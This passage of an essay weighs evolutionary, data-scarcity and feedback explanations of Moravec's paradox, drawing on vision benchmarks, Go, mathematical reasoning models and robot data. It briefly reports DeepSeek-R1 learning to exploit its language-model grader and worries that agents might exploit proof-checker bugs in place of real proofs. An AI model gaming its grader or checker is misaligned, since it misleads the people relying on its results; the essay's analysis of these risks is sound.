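| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 47,000 |

The formula does not depend on the length of the attempt. A language model might write 10,000 tokens, the words and word fragments it works with, before it gets its one grade, and that grade carries at most 1 bit. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. If it had given the correct token a probability of one in four each time, 10,000 tokens would carry 20,000 bits. This difference shows why Karpathy, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, compares reinforcement learning to "sucking supervision through a straw". The bit counts exaggerate the difference in useful information, though, because most of the pretraining bits concern choices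 of wording that have little to do with solving problems.

The table also shows why a task can be easy to check and still hard to learn. Anyone with a computer can check the factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them. But a machine that guesses the factors will almost never be right, so its grades are all failures and it learns nothing. Wei's fifth condition matters here because a score that shows which of two wrong answers is closer lets the machine learn before it gets any answer right.

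Human examples help for the same reason. If imitation raises a machine's success rate from one in a million to one in ten, each grade becomes about 22,000 times as informative. Data and feedback are partly substitutes, since a machine with a good checker can generate its own examples. But it usually needs some examples before the checker is of any use.

Grading errors reduce the information further. Suppose half of all attempts are good and the grader is wrong 10% of the time. A grade then carries 1 − H(0.1), or 0.53 bits. If the grader is wrong 30% of the time, a grade carries 0.12 bits, and the machine needs about eight grades to get as much information as one perfect grade provides. At 40%, it needs about 34. These figures assume the mistakes are random. If a grader consistently prefers confident writing, more grades will only teach the machine to write confidently.

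When an attempt involves many decisions, a single grade does not show which of them mattered. Suppose an attempt consists of 100 independent choices, each of which raises or lowers the final score by one point. To find out whether one choice helps, the machine has to compare attempts with and without it, while the other 99 choices push the score up and down at random. The machine needs about 400 attempts for the effect to be twice as large as the typical error in the comparison. With 1,000 choices, it needs about 4,000.

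Delayed feedback limits how often a learner can correct itself. A machine that waits for each result can revise its approach 86,400 times a day if a check takes a second, but only ten times a decade if it takes a year. Running many attempts in parallel produces more feedback, but no attempt can benefit from the results of the others. Long delays also tend to make feedback noisier, because more unrelated events affect the outcome in the meantime.

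All these limits apply to a learner that uses only the grade. People do better by reviewing an attempt to find where it went wrong. A machine can also learn from what it observes along the way, such as an error message or the movement of an object it has pushed. Silver and Sutton suggest that machines should build a model of the world that predicts the consequences of their actions, so that they can correct the model from every observation, even without a grade. The effect of weak feedback therefore depends on the learning method, and better methods would weaken the feedback explanation just as more recordings would weaken the data-scarcity explanation.

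### Predictions for four kinds of skill

The explanations make the same predictions about many skills. Handling objects is ancient and poorly recorded, so they all predict that machines will master it late. Programming is recent and has a huge public stock of code and automatic tests, so they all predict that machines will master it early. To decide between the explanations, we need to look at ancient skills with plenty of data and feedback, and recent skills with little of either.

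Scarce data and weak feedback don't always occur together. Few formal proofs exist, but a computer can check them perfectly, whereas novels are plentiful and nobody can grade one quickly or reliably. The data-scarcity explanation implies that machines should write good novels before they prove hard theorems, and the feedback explanation implies the opposite.

The evolutionary predictions below use the strong version of the claim, that old skills are hard for machines and recent ones are easy. A more cautious defender would commit only to the predictions about old skills. "Early" and "late" refer to the order in which machines reach human level, since none of the explanations includes dates.

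| Kind of skill | Evolutionary explanation | Data-scarcity and feedback explanations | Erdil's combined account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, with plentiful data and feedback (recognising objects in photographs) | Late | Early | In between, and earlier the more data there is |
| Old, with poor data and feedback (handling objects) | Late | Late | Last |
| Recent, with plentiful data and feedback (programming) | Early | Early | First |
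| Recent, with poor data and feedback (research judgment) | Early | Late | In between, and earlier if developers can produce the missing data |

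## Object recognition: an ancient skill learned from labelled images

Animals have recognised objects by sight for hundreds of millions of years, so the evolutionary explanation predicts that machines will master the skill late. The data-scarcity explanation predicts that they will master it early, because people have put billions of photographs on the internet.

Hand-written vision programs failed because a programmer had to specify which pixel values make up a cup. The same cup produces different values when it is turned, in shadow or half hidden behind a vase, so programmers had to keep adding exceptions to every rule. By the 2000s researchers were using machine learning for part of the job. They still designed the measurements that a program took from an image, such as the direction of the edges in each small region, but the program learned from labelled examples which measurements went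 with which object.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. Researchers gathered the photographs from the web and paid online workers to label them. Most earlier collections had only tens of thousands of images. A yearly contest used 1.2 million of the photographs, in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

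In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the team's network, which had 60 million adjustable numbers. Its first five layers were convolutional, meaning they looked for the same small patterns at every position in the image, and three more layers combined the results to choose a category. The network learned which patterns to look for from the labelled images. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors, which are chips that were developed for video games and do many simple sums at once.

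The runner-up had the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, so labels alone cannot explain the gap of eleven points. The idea was not new either, since convolutional networks had recognised handwritten digits in the 1980s. But a network of this size needed both the labels and the processors. Even with 1.2 million photographs, it tended to memorise its training set, so the team had to make extra examples by cropping and mirroring the originals. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%. One trained first on all 15 million ImageNet photographs had an error rate of 16.6%, although it also had an extra layer.

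The result also fits Moravec's hardware argument. The network needs about 1.4 billion arithmetic operations to classify one photograph. At ten photographs a second, and counting each operation as one instruction, that is 14,000 MIPS, close to the 10,000 Moravec had estimated for finding objects in clutter. A 500-MIPS computer of 1998 could have run the finished network on a photograph in about three seconds, but training it, which took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, would have needed about 30 years. McCarthy was therefore right that a slow computer could see if given the right program, but nobody could have written the network's 60 million parameters by hand, and finding them took the kind of computing power Moravec had asked for.

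Karpathy tested himself on the contest's photographs and got about 5% wrong, and by 2015 the best networks were below 4%. The comparison favours the machines a little, because more than a hundred of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, and naming breeds is not an ancient skill. Still, machines reached this standard almost a decade before any of them won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The evolutionary explanation correctly predicts that computers would master chess before object recognition, which they did in the 1990s, but it wrongly predicts the same for mathematics.

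Someone who defends Moravec's paradox only as the claim that old skills are hard can point to the number of labels machines were given. A child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture book, whereas the contest supplied about 1,200 photographs for each category. This difference fits Erdil's combined account, in which the brain has the better learning algorithm and machines make up for a worse one with more data. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the child has already spent years looking at the world without labels.

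### Varying the number of images

Data, processors and methods all improved together before 2012, so the contest cannot show how much each mattered. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Chen Sun and colleagues (2017) kept the network the same and changed the images it trained on. They used an internal Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. A program had assigned the labels, and about 20% were wrong, according to the survey *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021).

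After this pretraining, the researchers trained each network further on a standard test of finding objects in everyday scenes, scored out of 100. The network pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs scored 34.3, the one pretrained on the 300 million scored 36.7, and the one pretrained on both scored 37.4. Tests with smaller samples of the large collection showed that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase brought roughly the same gain. To check whether the variety of labels was responsible, the researchers repeated the training with only 941 categories that matched ImageNet's. *How much data do you need?* (2024) reports that the benefit came from the extra images rather than the extra labels.

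This is good evidence that data matter, but the gains are small. The larger collection had 250 times as many images as ImageNet and raised the score by 2.4 points, or about one point for each tenfold increase. Wrong labels probably reduced the gain, so correctly labelled images may help somewhat more. More data would also have been of little use to a laboratory without the computers to process them. Training took two months on 50 graphics processors, and the 2021 survey found that only larger networks could take full advantage of so many images.

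*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes a later increase in training data, from 300 million images to nearly 3 billion. The larger collection produced a better network with no other change, but the advantage appeared before the network had been trained on 300 million images. Neither network had yet been trained on any image twice, so the size of the collection could not have caused this early advantage. The new collection probably had better images or labels, and it had more categories, about 30,000.

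### Basic visual perception in 2026

An ImageNet label names an object, but people can also tell where things are, which way they face and how they would look from the other side. Researchers now test these abilities in multimodal models, which are language models that also take images as input.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, collected 388 visual puzzles that need little language or knowledge, based on textbooks and tests for children under 12. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. The gap varied a great deal from task to task:

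| Task | Adults (%) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a line through crossings to its end | 89.5 | 13.2 |
| Find identical figures | 80.0 | 14.7 |
| Count the blocks in a stack, including hidden ones | 100 | 20.5 |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0 | 30.0 |
| Choose the correct side view of a solid | 93.8 | 66.7 |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 |

The team also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children at one school. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, three-year-olds scored about 40%, six-year-olds 65% and twelve-year-olds 88%, while Gemini scored about 45% and GPT-5.2 about 20%. Gemini's lead over the three-year-olds amounts to one puzzle out of 20.

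Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". They think models translate an image into something like language before they reason about it, and lose whatever words cannot express. A phrase such as "a red car on a road" preserves the objects but not the exact curve of the road. In one puzzle, three tangled lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini described each route in words ("curves down", "goes left"), switched lines at a crossing and matched two of the three items to the wrong bin.

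This fits the data-scarcity explanation. People label photographs with the names of things, but hardly anyone writes down the path of a line or the angle of a shape. A model could therefore be trained on billions of captions that contain few examples of fine spatial perception.

Good feedback did not make up for the shortage of examples in the BabyVision team's one experiment. The team trained a small open model on 1,400 similar puzzles and rewarded correct answers. Its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and mazes fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers suggest that the training mainly encouraged longer written reasoning, which is little help in following a line. The result is only weak evidence against the feedback explanation, because ImageNet has about as many examples for a single category.

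Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 (2026), reported BabyVision scores of 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for its own model. These scores are close to the adult average, whereas six months earlier the best model had scored about half that average. But the newer models could write and run Python programs, for example to enlarge or measure part of an image. On ZeroBench, another hard visual test, the same tools raised Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%. The BabyVision puzzles had also been public since January, so developers could have trained on similar ones.

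With tools, models had nearly caught up with adults on this test by July, but the brain does not solve a maze by running a program. The lower scores without tools are a better guide to whether models perceive as people do. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of simple visual abilities, none of the models in the Kimi table reached 60%. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported in June that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could solve many image problems that the previous year's models could not, but described their geometric reasoning as "on par with young children".

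*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), the most recent large test, has 2,876 questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of them within three tries, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did well at following lines (84%) but badly at counting (27.5%). When asked to count the rings of a certain colour in a picture, it answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries; there were 106. It read the made-up word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "Grito", the Spanish for "shout", which is what such a bubble would normally contain.

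These scores are weak evidence of how often models misread ordinary pictures, because the researchers also removed questions that models already answered reliably. Narayanan objects to this kind of selection in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. It would produce a gap however well machines see in general.

A test designed for children avoids that problem. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used six tasks that psychologists had developed to measure children's abilities, along with results from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Models did well at matching words and sentences to pictures, but every model was at about the level of guessing on mental rotation, where the child picks which of two shapes is a turned copy rather than a mirror image. The strongest models tested were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, so the result may not hold for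 the models of late 2026.

Tan and colleagues point out that special-purpose vision networks can do mental rotation very well. This ancient skill is therefore within reach of machine learning, and it does not provide the example that the evolutionary explanation needs. General models lack either suitable training or a design that preserves the shapes in their visual input, but the evidence so far does not show which. Finding out would require training a general model on millions of spatial examples, as the Google team did with photographs.

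None of the explanations accounts well for the difficulty machines have with counting. It was the weakest ability in HumanSightBench, and in LEVANTE-bench counting objects in a picture was the hardest kind of mathematics question for the models, while children had more trouble with multiplication and fractions. Many animals can judge roughly which of two groups is larger, but counting to 106 requires number words, which are recent, so the evolutionary explanation gives no reason for machines to be worst at it. Data and feedback are not necessarily scarce either, since a simple program could draw a million pictures of rings and record the correct number for each.

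Developers may have had little reason to do so. Karpathy's remark that progress depends on what "labs care" about fits another of the model's scores. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items in screenshots, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% without tools, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a small button also takes precise spatial perception, but a model that operates a computer has to do it constantly, and companies sell that service. If this is the reason, machines lag at some visual skills because nobody has yet found it worthwhile to produce enough examples, which is easier to fix than being unable to produce them.

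## Board games and mathematics: few human records needed when answers can be checked

Go and mathematics are recent skills, so the evolutionary explanation predicts that machines will master them early. The feedback explanation predicts the same, because a computer can check who won a game or whether an answer is right. These skills are most useful for testing the data-scarcity explanation, since developers can remove the human examples and see whether a machine still learns.

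### Go without human games

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, far too many for a computer to search exhaustively. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in games between human experts and from games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

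Silver and colleagues then left out the human games in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Their program, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began by playing at random. Its single neural network took a board position and produced a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network alone. At the end of the game, the program recorded +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the moves chosen by the search and the result, which made the next search stronger.

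AlphaGo Zero overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that the program reached superhuman level after a couple of days of training and five million games. AlphaGo Zero then beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. It also discovered standard corner openings that human players study, and others outside traditional Go knowledge. The 100–0 score does not measure how much the human games had held AlphaGo back, because the new program also had a different design.

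Wins and losses were enough to train AlphaGo Zero partly because it played against itself. Its opponent was always equally strong, so each side won about half the time and each result carried close to one bit of information, the maximum for a win or a loss. Even so, five million games supply at most five million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. Most of the detail in the training signal came from the search, which used the exact rules to look ahead and gave the network a target for every move. AlphaGo Zero therefore depended on a perfect simulator as well as perfect scoring of finished games.

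Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go program without the search or human games. It reached roughly the original AlphaGo's level after five months on seven graphics processors.

Go is a clear counterexample to the claim that machines need human examples, though it is consistent with the broader claim that they need many examples from some source. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so AlphaGo Zero's five million games amount to about 27 such lifetimes. Its sample efficiency was low, but it could generate games easily and score them automatically by the rules.

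### Language models trained on checked answers

A program learning mathematics can't practice against an equally matched opponent the way it can in board games, and if it starts by writing random symbols, it will almost never produce a correct answer to learn from. Language models avoid this problem because pretraining already lets them answer some questions correctly.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company trained such a model to reason. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. For a version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it skipped the usual next step of training on worked solutions and went straight to reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check their work and reconsider.

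The company's training data included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, each with a known answer. A program compared the model's final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A second reward covered only the format, such as placing the reasoning between the right markers. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. Training made a solution more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares its reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

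advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The model produced 512 solutions per step, or about 5.3 million in total, which is close to the number of games AlphaGo Zero played. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%, well above the human average. The solutions also grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach, although the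 training did not directly reward these.

The model was given no human reasoning records at this stage, but its pretraining data had contained many. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages and e-books in that data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek believes this pretraining let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

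Checking answers also made up for a shortage of reasoning records by producing new ones, which proved very effective for training. DeepSeek took several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and a language model rewrite them to be more readable, and trained the base model to imitate them. This first stage of DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.0% on the AIME. A few thousand examples had therefore produced about 70% of the gain that took R1-Zero millions of attempts.

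DeepSeek's results on other tasks support the feedback explanation. Software engineering tests took a long time to run, so the company did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and the model improved little over its predecessor at it. Writing had no reliable automatic grade. When a language model supplied the grades, longer training taught DeepSeek-R1 to exploit the grader, so the company used such grades for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily tell whether they were correct. The comparison is useful because DeepSeek used the same pretrained model for all these tasks, although the pretraining data probably included more relevant text for some tasks than for others.

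### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to reason or only brings out abilities it got from pretraining. If the abilities came from pretraining, machines did well at mathematics partly because people had written so much of it down, and good feedback might not help as much in a field with few records.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is:

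1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right only 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts.

The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on all the mathematics tests. On one test, the larger base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school word problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on solutions from a stronger model did widen that range.

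Later experiments on small models found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved each within 64 attempts. Most of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format, but another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when format didn't count. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) used problems that base models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, and three models trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer than 10% of them. The paper suggests that the training may not have explored widely enough, and that the base models could still have learned.

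Other experiments did produce new abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model failed every puzzle in a test set, with 128 attempts at each, but solved them all after reinforcement learning in stages. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that training with a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems, let models solve some problems that their base models had failed in 256 attempts. Ordinary training slightly lowered the average score at 256 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes an intermediate position, tracing one model's gains on hard competition problems to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

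These findings are compatible. When every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce, so ordinary training works mainly on problems the model can already solve occasionally. A well-designed sequence of problems gives the model some early successes, which bring harder problems within reach.

Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability on longer tasks. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time completes it in about 60% of attempts. The first model may be able to produce every step that the second can, but in practice only the second can prove the theorem.

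Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so they are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning adds at that scale. But they show that human records matter even when answers are easy to check, because pretraining on those records usually enables a model's first successes.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check the proofs that DeepSeek had to leave out. Each step of a Lean proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. But people have written few proofs in Lean, because the work is slow. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), describes software engineers who spent a few spare hours at weekends on parts of the prime number theorem, making progress "slowly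 but surely". *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* noted that competition problems were especially rare in formal libraries.

Formal proof therefore combines scarce data with excellent feedback, which makes it a good test. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof got around the shortage as follows, according to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, and the explanation in lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*:

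1. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, without proofs.
2. A second model, the prover, trained on Lean's main library to learn the common moves in a proof.
3. The prover searched for proofs of the translated statements. Lean checked each attempt, and training reinforced the successful ones.
4. For a difficult contest problem, the system generated variations of it and trained on those until it could solve the original.

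The translations did not have to be accurate, because the prover can still practise on a mistranslated problem and Lean can still check the result. The variations in the last step play a similar role to an equal opponent in Go, since some are likely to be easy enough to solve but hard enough to learn from. This extra training raised AlphaProof's performance on hard problems by about 15 percentage points.

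Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the contest's hardest problem. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six.

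AlphaProof is strong evidence that machines can succeed despite a shortage of recorded solutions when a computer can check new ones. It still needed a million human-written problems and a library of definitions and proofs to start from. Problems are much easier to collect than formal proofs, but they too would be missing in a field whose questions nobody has written down.

### Mathematics at the end of 2026

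Machines have since passed the standard of the best competitors. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had achieved perfect scores on that year's Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. FrontierMath, a test run by Epoch AI, sets problems whose answers a program can check, and the hardest belong to its Tier 4. The best score on that tier was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

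Formal proof is no longer slow either. Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. People had already proved the theorem, but the agents had to translate a long argument into Lean. The team's human supervisors occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

AI has also solved open problems. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician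 just solved math's most famous problem*). If the supply of human-written formal proofs limited what AI could prove, this result should have been out of reach.

Lean can check each small result in a proof separately, whereas a single pass or fail on 17 million lines would give little help in finding a mistake. The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 175,187 modules, by the count in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Mathematicians can turn a problem that takes months into many thousands of smaller ones with immediate feedback, so feedback in mathematics is fast as well as accurate, even when the final theorem is very hard.

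The checker itself also has to be reliable, and mathematics is one of the few fields where that reliability can be proved. In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had seen no agent do this unless told to look for such bugs, but he still wrote a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result. It was ready in time for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified within a day using this and several other checkers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They also confirmed that the proof establishes the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined beforehand.

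These successes fit the evolutionary explanation, since mathematics is recent in evolutionary terms, but they do not favour it over the feedback explanation. The evolutionary explanation also explains little about the timing. Theorem-proving programs stalled around 1970, and machines did not reach an Olympiad medal standard until 2024. The evolutionary age of mathematics hardly changed in those five decades, while computing power, pretraining and reinforcement learning improved enormously. The feedback explanation alone cannot account for the timing either, because computers could check formal proofs long before they could find difficult ones.

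The results count against the simple form of the data-scarcity explanation, which implied that machines would write good novels before proving hard theorems. Machines have now proved some of the hardest theorems, while nobody has a test for whether a machine has written a good novel. The results are still consistent with a more flexible version, in which machines need examples but can produce their own when a checker is available.

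Narayanan's objection to selective examples applies here too, because AI companies might have chosen famous problems that suited their systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, makes this point about the earlier results but thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different. He argues, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that people had named it in advance for decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test". The result makes selection a less convincing explanation of AI's success in mathematics, but mathematical answers are unusually easy to test, so it is only limited evidence about other fields.

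People also chose nearly all of these problems. Committees set the Olympiad problems, mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, and the Riemann hypothesis had been famous for more than a century. Alpöge also directed the work towards a simpler setting that suggested how the proof might go, although Claude supplied much of the technical argument in areas Alpöge had not mastered. Recognising which problems are valuable is a different skill from solving them, and a proof checker cannot test it.

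Claude's earlier attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in August 2026, is a partial exception. Claude failed but improved a related bound, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product. It offered to write up the findings as a paper and recommended that a number theorist check them. Picking out a publishable result from a failed attempt takes some judgment, but a person had chosen the hypothesis, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians had to work out what was new.

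## Robot manipulation: an ancient skill with little recorded data

Handling objects is an ancient skill with few usable recordings, so the evolutionary and data-scarcity explanations both predict that machines will master it late. Robots have been clumsy at it for decades, which supports both explanations equally well and makes it the hardest case to interpret.

The more informative evidence comes from 2025 and 2026, when companies recorded far more object handling than anyone had before. If scarce data caused the lag, robots should have improved quickly as the recordings accumulated. They should have improved slowly, or stopped well short of human performance, if people owe their skill mainly to long natural selection.

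### The 100,000-year data gap

Researchers in object recognition could use billions of photographs already on the internet, and only had to add labels. A robot needs video paired with a record of the corresponding movements, which hardly anyone had a reason to make until recently. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large model of text and images. The largest reported set of robot data came to about one year.

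Goldberg credits the conversion to Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence and does not show the working, but a version for text alone needs only three assumptions. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, and an adult reads about 240 words a minute:

14.8 trillion tokens × 0.75 words per token = 11.1 trillion words

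11.1 trillion words ÷ 240 words per minute = 46 billion minutes

46 billion minutes ÷ 526,000 minutes per year = 88,000 years

This comparison assumes a person who reads around the clock, which is fairer because the robot figure also counts every hour of recording. At eight hours a day, the reading would take about 264,000 years.

By April 2026 the robotics company Generalist had collected 500,000 hours of data, or about 57 years. That reduces the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750, although Generalist recorded people rather than robots. The size of the gap depends on the unit. Generalist's latest model produces 100 movement commands a second. At that rate, 500,000 hours contain 180 billion commands, and DeepSeek's token count is only about 80 times larger. But a hand moves very little in a hundredth of a second, so each command adds much less information than a word does, and neither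 ratio measures how much data a robot needs.

Goldberg said that at the collection rates of the time, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. By late 2025, Generalist was adding about 10,000 hours of data a week, or about 60 years of data per year, which would shorten the wait to about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, the wait would be about 11 years.

Goldberg explains why other possible sources of data fall short. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is very hard. Simulators can generate any amount of data and work well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but not for handling objects, because grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction that nobody can measure precisely. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

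Walking and handling objects are both ancient skills, but animals had walked on land for roughly 300 million years before primates evolved grasping hands. The evolutionary explanation therefore suggests that walking should be harder for machines. The data-scarcity explanation suggests that handling should be harder, since engineers can simulate walking. Robots have in fact made more progress at walking. The feedback explanation fits this result equally well, because simulators also provide instant feedback. Machines have still not fully mastered walking. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Brooks considers two-legged robots still unsafe to stand near while they walk.

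### The debate over whether data will solve robotics

In May 2025, Goldberg moderated a debate between six roboticists at the end of a large robotics conference in Atlanta. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) summarized the debate in *Data will solve robotics and automation*, published in the journal *Science Robotics*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports the main arguments.

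Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data-driven methods. Rus said that equations work well in controlled environments but fail outside them, and that no equations from first principles capture a task like folding laundry. Her team records volunteers cooking, using sensors that track their joints, muscles, gaze and fingertip pressure. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes. Previously, programmers had to write instructions for such recoveries.

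Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for mathematical models. Billard said that robotics differs from language and vision because real-world data are scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. Kaelbling warned that systems without models work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where a failure could injure someone. Park said that data alone cannot fully capture the principles of motion, force and control found in physics and biology. The sixth speaker, Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech, wanted to combine the approaches, because robots trained only on raw data had struggled with rare situations that a physics model could predict.

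Billard's objection is largely the data-scarcity explanation of why robots lag, and it weakens as people collect more data. Kaelbling's concerns when to trust a robot, which matters even if the robot is usually skilful. Park's comes closest to the evolutionary explanation, because animals are born with some of the structure that he wants engineers to build in. But engineers can write down principles of physics themselves, so even his argument does not imply that an old skill must be hard to reproduce.

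Goldberg expects the data-driven approach to succeed eventually but doubts that it will happen soon. He recommends putting robots to work now with a mixture of learning and conventional engineering, so that they collect data on the job. His company, Ambi Robotics, has gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He says the largest collection for training general robots holds one year of data. Ambi's is far larger but covers a narrow task. Hours of recording are therefore a poor measure of the supply of training data unless the recorded activities vary.

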